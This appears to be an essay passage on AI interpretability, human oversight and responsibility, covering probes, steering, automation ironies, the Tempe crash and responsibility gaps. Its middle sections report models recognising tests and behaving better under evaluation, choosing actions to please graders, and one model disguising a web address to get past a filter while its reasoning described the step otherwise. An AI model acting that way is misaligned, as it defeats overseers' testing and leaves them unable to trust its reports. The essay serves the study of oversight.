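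But the hospital can follow that rule only if somebody notices that the task has changed. A readable model helps, because most doctors would find a line odd if it lowered a patient's predicted risk for having asthma. The researchers came to prefer less accurate models in which they could see and adjust the weight given to asthma. Reading the model shows the hospital where to look, but the 15% figure has to come from medical knowledge or another study.

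The comparison with aspirin is also weaker for driverless cars. Aspirin is the same molecule every year, and human bodies change slowly, so an old record remains a fair guide. A driverless car's software keeps changing, and the car may move to a new city. Its makers can't tell from its record alone whether its success will carry over, so they must either know why it succeeded or test it again.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. This distinction seems right, because a doctor who knows about a patient's asthma can overrule a bad score, but nobody is in a position to do that when a machine acts alone.

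### Finding features and testing their effects

Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of a network to find out what it has learned. When a network processes a picture or a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to concepts people have words for. A single number rarely corresponds to one such concept, because networks represent many concepts as overlapping patterns, which is called superposition.

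The simplest tool is a probe. To find the pattern for "somebody will grade this work", researchers run a language model on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they mention grading, and subtract the average activations:

d = average(h with grading) − average(h without grading).

Here h is the list of activations. If the averages are (4, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 2), then d = (3, 0, 0). The researchers score a new text by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in d and adding the results. Activations of (3.5, 0, 5) score 10.5 and activations of (0.5, 6, 1) score 1.5, so the first text's activations probably represent grading and the second's probably don't. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

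A high probe score shows that the network contains the information, though the network may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers use a method called steering, in which they change the activations while the network is running and watch its output. Suppose engineers suspect that reflections cause the grocery robot's falls, and a probe finds a pattern that appears whenever the pavement shines. They can suppress the pattern and see whether the robot's estimate of the kerb's edge moves back to the right place. If it does, the pattern helps cause the error. If nothing changes, the pattern may have no effect on the estimate, or the network may store the same information elsewhere too.

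Probes find only what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …, with most of the a's equal to zero.

People then name each feature based on the texts that activate it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods that the AI company Anthropic used on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion and guilt over wrongdoing. Anthropic's researchers chose which features to examine more closely by calculating how much a small change in each one would alter the model's output.

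### Models that recognise tests

These tools have become important because some language models behave differently when they are being tested. Under the 3/r rule from road testing, 300 tests without misbehaviour show with 95% confidence that a system misbehaves less than 1% of the time. But suppose a model misbehaves in exactly 1% of real tasks, recognises 95% of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Only the other 15 or so tests provide any evidence, so the model has an 86% chance of passing all 300 (0.99¹⁵), instead of the 5% chance it would have if it recognised none. More tests of the same kind would reveal this only slowly.

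Steering is a more direct check. Researchers find the activations that represent "this is a test", suppress them, and repeat the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the new model and its safety tests, included such experiments. Some of these experiments used honeypots, which are situations built to tempt a model into misbehaving.

Anthropic repeated the check on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to passages quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, suppressing these representations modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, but had little effect on the other tests. Anthropic concluded that the model might assist misuse more often in real use than in its ordinary tests.

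It also offered a more innocent explanation, that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognizes a suspicious request, in which case it would also ask this when dealing with a real criminal. thezvi remarks that this shouldn't be very hard to check. The steering was also incomplete, since it reduced how often the model wrote about being tested but had much less effect on the representations it didn't put into words.

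When Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 in April, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. The company called this internal evidence moderately concerning and changed its assessment, but still released the model.

Anthropic reports that the internal representations of its later model Claude Sonnet 5 appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though so far with only modest effects on behaviour. This finding could give a regulator some comfort, but it covers only the effects that the available tools can detect.

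### What Anthropic found in Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a much larger search. Researchers ran probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. A program based on Claude sorted the transcripts with the highest scores, and people read the worst ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this search exposed, but it never used the probe scores to train the model. That was probably wise, because such training would reward any bad behaviour the probes missed.

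The researchers also used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions. In one test, the model had instructions not to access the internet directly, but it disguised a web address to get past a filter. Its written reasoning presented this step as a check on whether the network was reachable, but the tool described it as a trick to bypass the filter.

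In another case, the model gave a detailed description of an image that was missing from its input. Anyone who knew this could see that the answer was wrong, but the tool also indicated that the model's activity represented the description as made up, which suggests a different repair than faulty vision would need. Engineers benefit in the same way if they can tell whether a speeding car has the wrong speed limit or has the right one and exceeds it anyway.

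A third case shows the limits of this evidence. Mythos 5 added to a malware manual that somebody had started in its name, then refused to go on. Its text didn't mention a test, but the tool's descriptions repeatedly did. Anthropic could not determine whether suspicion of a test had contributed to the refusal, and the model might have refused a real user too.

To measure how common such hidden awareness was, the researchers sampled 50 random points in each coding transcript from another version of the model, which differed from the final one in important ways. They used a Claude program to check whether the description at each point mentioned a grader. The most common kind was passive awareness, where the activity reflected only that somebody would grade the work. Sometimes the descriptions suggested that the model was choosing its actions to please the grader, almost only in tasks that Anthropic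 had already classed as easy to exploit. The researchers found effects mainly on superficial habits of communication, and saw no reason to think this awareness was seriously damaging the model's behaviour overall.

Anthropic warns that the tool that writes the English descriptions can hallucinate, and it does not treat them as reliable readings of the model's thoughts, so the researchers checked the grader results against probes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier card, notes that most of the evaluators came from the same family as the model under evaluation, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies when a Claude program reads descriptions of Claude's activations. A check by a different company's model, or by people with access to the activations, would be better evidence than repeating the same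 procedure.

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that looking inside models might let developers block every trick for getting round their safeguards. He also thought that opacity keeps AI out of safety-critical uses, because developers can't fully set limits on its behaviour. A related argument is that people need to look inside a system because a clever enough one could tell them whatever they wanted to hear, while faking its internal activity seems much harder.

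Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to see interpretability as a path to highly reliable safeguards. He rejects that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argues that its supporters see the flaws in judging a system by its outputs but overlook equally deep flaws in judging it by its internals. Superposition makes the patterns inside a network harder to distinguish, and even the best tools make errors. It is also very hard to prove that a system is not deceptive. Researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of a network or 99.99% to rule it out.

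Some readers thought partial understanding could do more than that. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a network, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of a network they cover. The proposal is therefore far from practical, though this does not show that it would fail.

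A different reply pointed to probes that detect strategic deception with a reported accuracy of 95–99%. That accuracy is less impressive when deception is rare. Suppose 100 transcripts in a million are deceptive, and a probe catches 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms to find 99 real cases. That could still be useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but not for blocking every flagged action. Nanda also said he would be shocked if probes reached more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar conditions. As in the pneumonia example, a probe's test record may not hold in new conditions.

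According to the strongest reply, Nanda's doubts are justified but internal evidence is still necessary. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, those answers can't show which is which. Two models that behaved identically in every possible situation would be equally safe, but no set of tests covers every situation. Companies also train models to sound friendly, so a commercial model's activations may be a better guide to its behaviour than its words.

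Nanda would keep interpretability as one tool among several. An extra check is most valuable when it fails for different reasons from the others, as with the hospital robot's two sensors. By December, when he gave the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now favour methods they can test on a concrete task. He cited the experiments on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than more complicated methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called probes "a really simple, really boring technique" that works. This aim is more modest than complete understanding, and it suits decisions about deployment, which require predicting and correcting the behaviour that matters.

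Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another program can search that text for signs of bad intent. Nanda thought such monitoring might be more useful than interpretability in the near term, because a model at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps. Critics replied that future systems may work through those steps in a form people can't read. Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning somewhat denser and harder to follow than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

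Researchers in a field called AI control plan for the possibility that nobody can trust a model's words or readings of its activations. They rely mostly on limiting what the system can do. For example, a hospital robot without a key to the drugs cupboard can't open it, whatever its network has learned.

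## What operators and supervisors understand

Withholding the key to a cupboard works for a robot that doesn't need to open it, but most machines can't be useful without being able to do some harm. Their owners therefore usually put a person in charge. Oversight means the arrangements that let people watch a system and stop or correct it. An engineer may know that the hospital robot fails to detect dark coats, but this protects a visitor only if the engineer fixes the fault, or if the nurse with the stop button has heard about it and is looking at the right moment.

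### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about people who once ran an industrial plant by hand and now watch a computer run it. She argued that designers automate because they regard human operators as unreliable, but leave operators the tasks that the designers couldn't automate, which often means handling emergencies.

Operators lose their manual skills when a computer runs the plant. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may be a beginner again when the computer fails. Something unusual is probably wrong with the plant by then, so running it takes more skill than normal. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. People who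 ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Operators also find it hard to keep watching a system. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

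When a machine improves and fails less often, its supervisor may get less practice and pay less attention. These effects can cancel the benefit of the improvement.

| The machine fails | The supervisor catches | A failure gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours | 95% | Once in 20,000 hours |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 50% | Once in 20,000 hours |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 20% | Once in 12,500 hours |

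In the second row, the machine is ten times more reliable yet the public is no safer, and in the third row the public is less safe than before. But a machine that fails less than once in 20,000 hours is safer than the original combination of machine and supervisor, even if the supervisor catches none of its failures.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce unknown faults, so training has to teach general strategies as well as specific responses. She thought the response to a failure that develops within seconds had to be automatic, and that the plant should not be built if this was impossible and the consequences of failure would be too severe. The most successful systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely intervene. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The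 ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked at three fields that depend on complex technology and found that the ironies persisted.

### Trust that matches reliability

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See called trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People with calibrated trust rely on a machine as much as its reliability warrants. Someone who overtrusts the grocery robot doesn't stop it in time, while someone who distrusts it stops it at every kerb, so it saves them little work.

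Trust can be right on average and still be badly calibrated. If the robot handles 99% of dry kerbs and 80% of wet ones, and nine kerbs in ten are dry, it succeeds about 97% of the time. A remote operator who expects 97% everywhere is right overall but will check far too rarely when it rains. A one-sentence warning from the engineers about wet kerbs would correct this.

Sometimes people have the relevant information and rely on the machine anyway. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. While the volunteers completed a survey behind a closed door, the experimenters filled the hallway with smoke, which set off the fire alarms. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing away from the way they had come in, contradicting an emergency exit sign. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot.

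The experimenters then tried more obvious failures. Some people followed the robot even after a staff member had told them it was broken, and across the versions 95% either followed it or stood beside it. Most said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people astray.

The samples were small, and some volunteers may have assumed that a university would not let them get hurt. But the volunteers treated the robot's directions as a sign of what its makers knew, although the robot might have been malfunctioning, and that reasoning would also apply outside the laboratory.

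### When explanations help

An obvious remedy is to show people how a machine reaches its answers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this in a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The models made identical predictions, but some participants could see the formula, such as how much each bathroom added to the price, while others saw only the result.

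People who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see inside a model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as a price that was far too high for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The cause was probably information overload, as participants busy with the numbers paid less attention to the odd apartment. This is consistent with Rudin's experience with New York's electrical grid, where reading the results exposed errors in the data, because Rudin's team could take its time over one problem. These participants had to price one apartment after another, which is closer to an operator's job.

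Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the participants gave advice, sometimes with an explanation. The advice improved the results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

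This can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose an AI is right about 80 reviews out of 100. An explanation raises people's acceptance of its right answers from 90% to 95%, which gains 4 correct judgements, and of its wrong answers from 50% to 70%, which loses 4. The total is the same, but people now catch 6 of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of 10. For a hospital robot, that change is harmful if a needless stop causes a minute's delay and a missed error injures somebody.

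*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), reports that explanations reduced overreliance in five studies of 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI's explanation was a highlighted route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. On easy mazes, explanations made little difference because people could solve the mazes unaided. On hard mazes, checking the highlighted route took much less effort than finding one, and people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were harder to check helped less. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

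An explanation helps when checking it is much easier than doing the task and mistakes in it are visible. A remote operator could benefit from a line on the camera picture showing where the robot's software places the kerb, since anyone can see when the line is on the road. A list of the network's most active features might help a developer studying the same fault, but an operator with two seconds to decide can't check it.

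### What each party knew in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's records, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence of events.

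| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | An unknown object or a vehicle, by turns | Predicted that she would stand still or continue along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Made the same predictions |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
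| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

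Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not signal when the delay began. The car also would not brake hard to soften a collision if the hardest braking the engineers allowed could not prevent it. The design therefore relied most on the driver when the software was least able to handle the situation.

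The company knew that people walk into the road. It trained its drivers with motorised dummies, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the software still made no allowance for jaywalkers.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking during automated driving, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. A British test centre repeated the scene with a dummy on a closed track, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed substantially.

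Uber also knew that some of its drivers broke the rule against using phones. Managers caught 18 of them from April 2017 to February 2018. Cameras recorded drivers throughout each trip, but managers rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. In autumn 2017, Uber removed the second employee from each car, partly so that it could run more cars.

The driver had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in automated mode. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and back up 1 second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

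The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system. They also blamed Uber for doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. More training on the software's limits would probably not have saved the pedestrian, since the driver's training had already covered them.

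Uber's later changes support this. It restored the second employee and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. Its engineers left the Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second delay, and made the software keep an object's history and allow for jaywalkers. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Much of the knowledge behind these changes was available before the crash, and the software changes don't depend on anyone in the car paying attention.

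### Supervising software agents

Programmers now supervise software in a similar way. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed automatically. Anthropic published a study of their habits in February 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

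People may be approving routine steps and intervening when something looks wrong, but a user who interrupted at random could also reach 9%. To know whether trust is calibrated, we would need to know whether people interrupted the turns that contained mistakes. The rise in automatic approval is also ambiguous. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's text, cautions that some users may have changed the default setting to suit a preference for independence. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

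Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, short enough for anyone to watch. But by January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and Bainbridge thought people could not watch effectively for more than half an hour.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test of what approval achieves. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission request. Only 143 testers refused it. About 17% of testers refused it when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands.

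| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5% (right-hand column). If the testers and the classifier had failed for unrelated reasons, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so a person backing up the classifier adds less protection than an independent check would.

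Anthropic ran this study on its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been more careless than a programmer with a live database. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic adds that real users approve 97% of requests, but that figure alone is weak evidence because most commands are harmless.

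The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. Some of these rejections must come down to taste, but a plan is also easier to judge than a command. A plan describes the work in terms the user knows, while the user may not be able to tell from a line of code that it deletes something important. This fits the maze experiments, in which people checked the AI when checking was easy.

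In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic reports that, among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so part of this difference may come from the kind of work they did.

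The change brings back some of Bainbridge's ironies. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the user goes back to approving each action by hand. People who have stopped reading commands then have to judge them in the sessions where the agent has repeatedly tried something that looked dangerous. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. The decline from 17% to 5% suggests that they will review these changes better if such requests are rare. A user who approves everything has formal control over the agent, but hardly the "meaningful human control" that some ethicists demand.

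### Believing that one understands

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named it in 2002, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how each one worked. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices.

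This predicts that supervisors' confidence will be a poor guide to how ready they are to oversee a system. Instead of asking nurses whether they feel comfortable with a robot, a hospital could ask them what it will do if a visitor in a dark coat is standing in the doorway, and why.

Researchers who study AI-assisted programming describe a related problem, epistemic debt, which builds up when people's software does more and more but their understanding of it doesn't keep pace. A programmer may accept thousands of working lines from an agent and discover the debt months later, when one of them has to be changed. If the idea is right, oversight will look healthy until something goes wrong, because the output depends on the machine, and an organisation that still employs people who once did the work themselves will cope at first. Bainbridge reported the same worry about plants that relied on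 the skills of former manual operators.

Epistemic debt and complacency need different remedies. The driver in Tempe understood her task but wasn't watching the road, so a camera that chimed when she looked away could have helped her. A supervisor with a lot of epistemic debt may watch every screen and still not recognise a fault or know how to correct it. That supervisor needs practice.

Bloomfield recommends "designed friction", meaning pauses and questions that make reviewers work through an argument before they accept it. He would also give reviewers plausible material with deliberate flaws, and take away their automated help to see whether they can still defend their conclusions. He describes this work as preliminary. The evidence for epistemic debt comes from programming, so it is uncertain how far it applies to hospitals or control rooms. Anthropic's requests for permission also added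 friction, but most testers clicked through them. Questions that reviewers must answer in their own words would be harder to dismiss but much slower.

Planted flaws can make reviewers think a machine is less reliable than it is. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Reviewers should therefore learn soon afterwards which flaws were planted, or see planted flaws only in drills.

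## Ethical arguments about deploying machines nobody can fully predict

After the crash in Tempe, investigators could name people who had done something wrong. Some philosophers expect learning machines to cause a different kind of harm, in which everyone did their job properly and nobody could have foreseen the result.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because nobody could predict or control the machine that caused it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their combined argument has five steps.

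1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could have predicted or controlled what caused it.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns its behaviour.
3. So a learning machine will sometimes do harm for which nobody is responsible.
4. It is wrong to use a machine to kill people if nobody would be responsible for the deaths.
5. So it is wrong to use learning machines to kill people.

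Matthias argued that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap, but he didn't call for a ban. He thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so society would have to face the gap. Sparrow drew the stronger conclusion for war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong people, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish an aircraft.

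The second step is true of single events but often false of totals. A company whose delivery robots fall at one in 1,000 wet kerbs can't predict which crossing will cause a fall. But if the robots make 100,000 such crossings a year, it can expect about 100 falls and be practically certain of more than 50. We already blame people for harm they could foresee only in this general way. For example, we blame a drunk driver for hitting someone even though he couldn't have known whom he would hit.

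The usual argument about unanticipated kinds of harm is that a person who knowingly releases an unpredictable machine is responsible for that choice, whatever the machine then does. Wood and Rebera (2026) mention a legal version of this argument in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. Using an opaque system may be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability could lead to danger, even if they can't foresee the particular accident.

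The philosopher Deborah Johnson has argued that technical complexity alone never creates a responsibility gap. In her view, people can design machines that nobody controls or machines that stay well within human control, and other people decide whether to accept them, so any gap is the result of human choices. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes her at length.

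The reply is stronger against Matthias than against Sparrow. A commander who sends out a well-tested aircraft may have taken a small and reasonable risk. If the aircraft then bombs the surrendering soldiers, a court can ask whether the risk was reasonable, but it can't convict the commander or anyone else of deliberately killing prisoners, because nobody meant to.

Step 4 determines whether that makes the aircraft wrong to use. In most of life, people accept some harm for which nobody is to blame. Aspirin occasionally causes a fatal bleed in a patient whose doctor did everything right, but that is no reason to ban it. Sparrow thinks war is different, because killing people on purpose is permissible only if somebody can be held responsible for their deaths. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't apply to a robot that carries groceries, whose owners are trying not to hurt anyone. For that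 robot, it seems enough to require somebody to compensate the victims and repair the fault.

An institution could also formally close the responsibility gap by naming a responsible person in advance. UNIDIR warns that the designers and operators of autonomous weapons could then become "designated scapegoats" for systems they can't reasonably understand or control. If a hospital makes a nurse answerable for its robot without telling her about dark coats or giving her time to watch it, the hospital has someone to blame but its visitors are no safer.

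### How understanding changes blame

More understanding tends to close the gap, but it can do so without reducing any harm. The company with the wet-kerb fault could be in any of four positions.

| What the company knew about wet kerbs | Falls in a year | What people can fairly blame it for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no reasonable test would have shown the fault | 100 | Perhaps nothing |
| Nothing, because it never tested in the rain | 100 | Failing to test |
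| It knew of the fault and changed nothing | 100 | The falls |
| It knew of the fault and repaired it | 2 | Perhaps nothing |

The pavement is equally dangerous for pedestrians in the first three rows, even though the engineers' discovery has closed the responsibility gap in the third, where the company can no longer say that the falls surprised it.

Foreseen harm is harder to excuse, so a company may prefer not to find out what harm its machines could do. Philosophers call ignorance culpable when people are to blame for it. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen, unaware of the danger only because he hasn't read a recent medical journal. Avoiding the truth on purpose seems even worse. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that people can count as knowing a fact if they believe it is probably true and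 take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

The new robot that has a 20% chance of being dangerous shows why the rule on ignorance matters. A sound robot is worth 10 to the company, a dangerous one does 100 units of harm, and the test catches 90% of dangerous ones. If a court makes the company pay only for faults it knew about, launching without the test is worth 8 to the company, because any harm falls on other people. Testing first and launching only after a pass is also worth 8, minus the price of the test, so the company has no reason to buy the test.

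If the court also charges the company for faults that the test would have revealed, launching untested is worth 8 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = −10, while testing first is still worth 8 minus the price of the test. The company will then pay almost 8 for the test, and the expected harm to the public falls from 20 to 2. Excusing companies for faults they didn't know about therefore rewards them for not testing, at least when the test is cheap.

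Some philosophers, including Gideon Rosen, think that people are less often to blame for their ignorance than this suggests. On their view, ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong, and a manager who never thought about rain may not have committed one. They may be right about how much blame the manager deserves, but this is a weak objection to the court's rule, which is meant to make somebody think about rain. It also doesn't excuse a company like Uber, which knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks and tested software that made no allowance for them.

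### The public as experimental subjects

Nobody is to blame for ignorance that no test before launch could have removed. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, asks what a developer owes the public in that situation. He calls a technology experimental if people have operated it too little to readily judge its benefits and risks from experience. A new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental. After more than fifty years of use, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste for up to 10,000 years still is.

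He argues that even after every reasonable effort to anticipate the effects of an experimental technology, introducing it will probably produce some that nobody expected. Introducing it is therefore an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one. Experiments on people have to meet ethical conditions, so introducing such a technology does too.

The argument is persuasive largely because of its comparison with medicine. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post about the framework, points out that a revolutionary cancer drug would have needed perhaps a decade of trials before anyone could sell it. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007 without similar trials, although nobody could predict its social effects.

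In medicine, the best-known condition is informed consent. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed it for technology too. Van de Poel finds this unworkable, partly because it is hard to identify everyone a technology might affect. Even if everyone could be identified, requiring each person's consent would let any one of them veto the technology, however much it benefited the rest. A patient's refusal of a drug mainly affects that patient, but a resident could refuse the risk from a chemical plant only by blocking the plant for the whole town.

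His other reason is that consent is informed only if people get the information a reasonable person would need, and for an experimental technology that information may not exist. Doctors running drug trials usually know at least which effects are possible, but a robotaxi company can't tell a neighbourhood about hazards it hasn't thought of. It can honestly say that there may be some, but that doesn't give residents much to weigh.

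Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group representing the people at risk could consent on their behalf. Van de Poel asks whether the group would have to be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would again give each member a veto, and it is doubtful whether a majority decision would still count as informed consent.

He therefore starts from four broader principles of medical ethics and derives sixteen conditions, after comparing three codes for research on human subjects.

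| Principle | Conditions for an acceptable experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | No other reasonable way of learning about the risks and benefits remains. People monitor the effects and protect privacy. They are able and willing to change or stop the experiment. They contain the risks as far as is reasonable. They scale up deliberately. They keep the arrangements flexible, so that society doesn't get locked in. They don't undermine society's resilience. |
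| Do good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits. Everyone's responsibilities are clear. |
| Respect autonomy | The subjects have information about the experiment. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it. The subjects can influence it. They can withdraw from it. |
| Be just | Vulnerable people stay out of it, get extra protection or particularly benefit. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. Harm is reversible, or somebody compensates for it. |

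Van de Poel deliberately leaves out of his list of conditions any requirement that benefits outweigh risks, because weighing them takes fairly accurate knowledge of both, which people lack. Many of his conditions limit the damage from surprises instead of trying to predict them. This approach is his answer to Collingridge's dilemma, which is that technologies are easy to change only while their effects are unknown.

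Deploying a few machines before deploying many can reveal the same fault with much less harm, though it may take a few weeks longer. Suppose each delivery robot crosses 100 wet kerbs in a rainy week and falls at one in 1,000, and engineers need a week to notice the fault. With ten robots, they can expect one fall in that week and have a 63% chance of seeing at least one. With a thousand robots, they are almost certain to see the fault, but about 100 robots will have fallen into the road by then.

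Other conditions are harder to meet on a public street. A pedestrian can withdraw from a robotaxi trial only by staying off the roads where the taxis drive. Van de Poel treats his conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, not as a checklist. Philosophical Disquisitions finds this sensible but asks which conditions, if any, are essential, and doubts that markets for digital products would ever adopt them. Unless it is clear which conditions are essential, a company can always claim an overriding reason for not meeting an inconvenient one. City council approval offers some protection, because someone other than the company then judges the reason.

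### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the further condition that such machines stay under "meaningful human control". UNIDIR noted in 2016 that governments had not defined the phrase precisely or agreed on it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly, through two requirements, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

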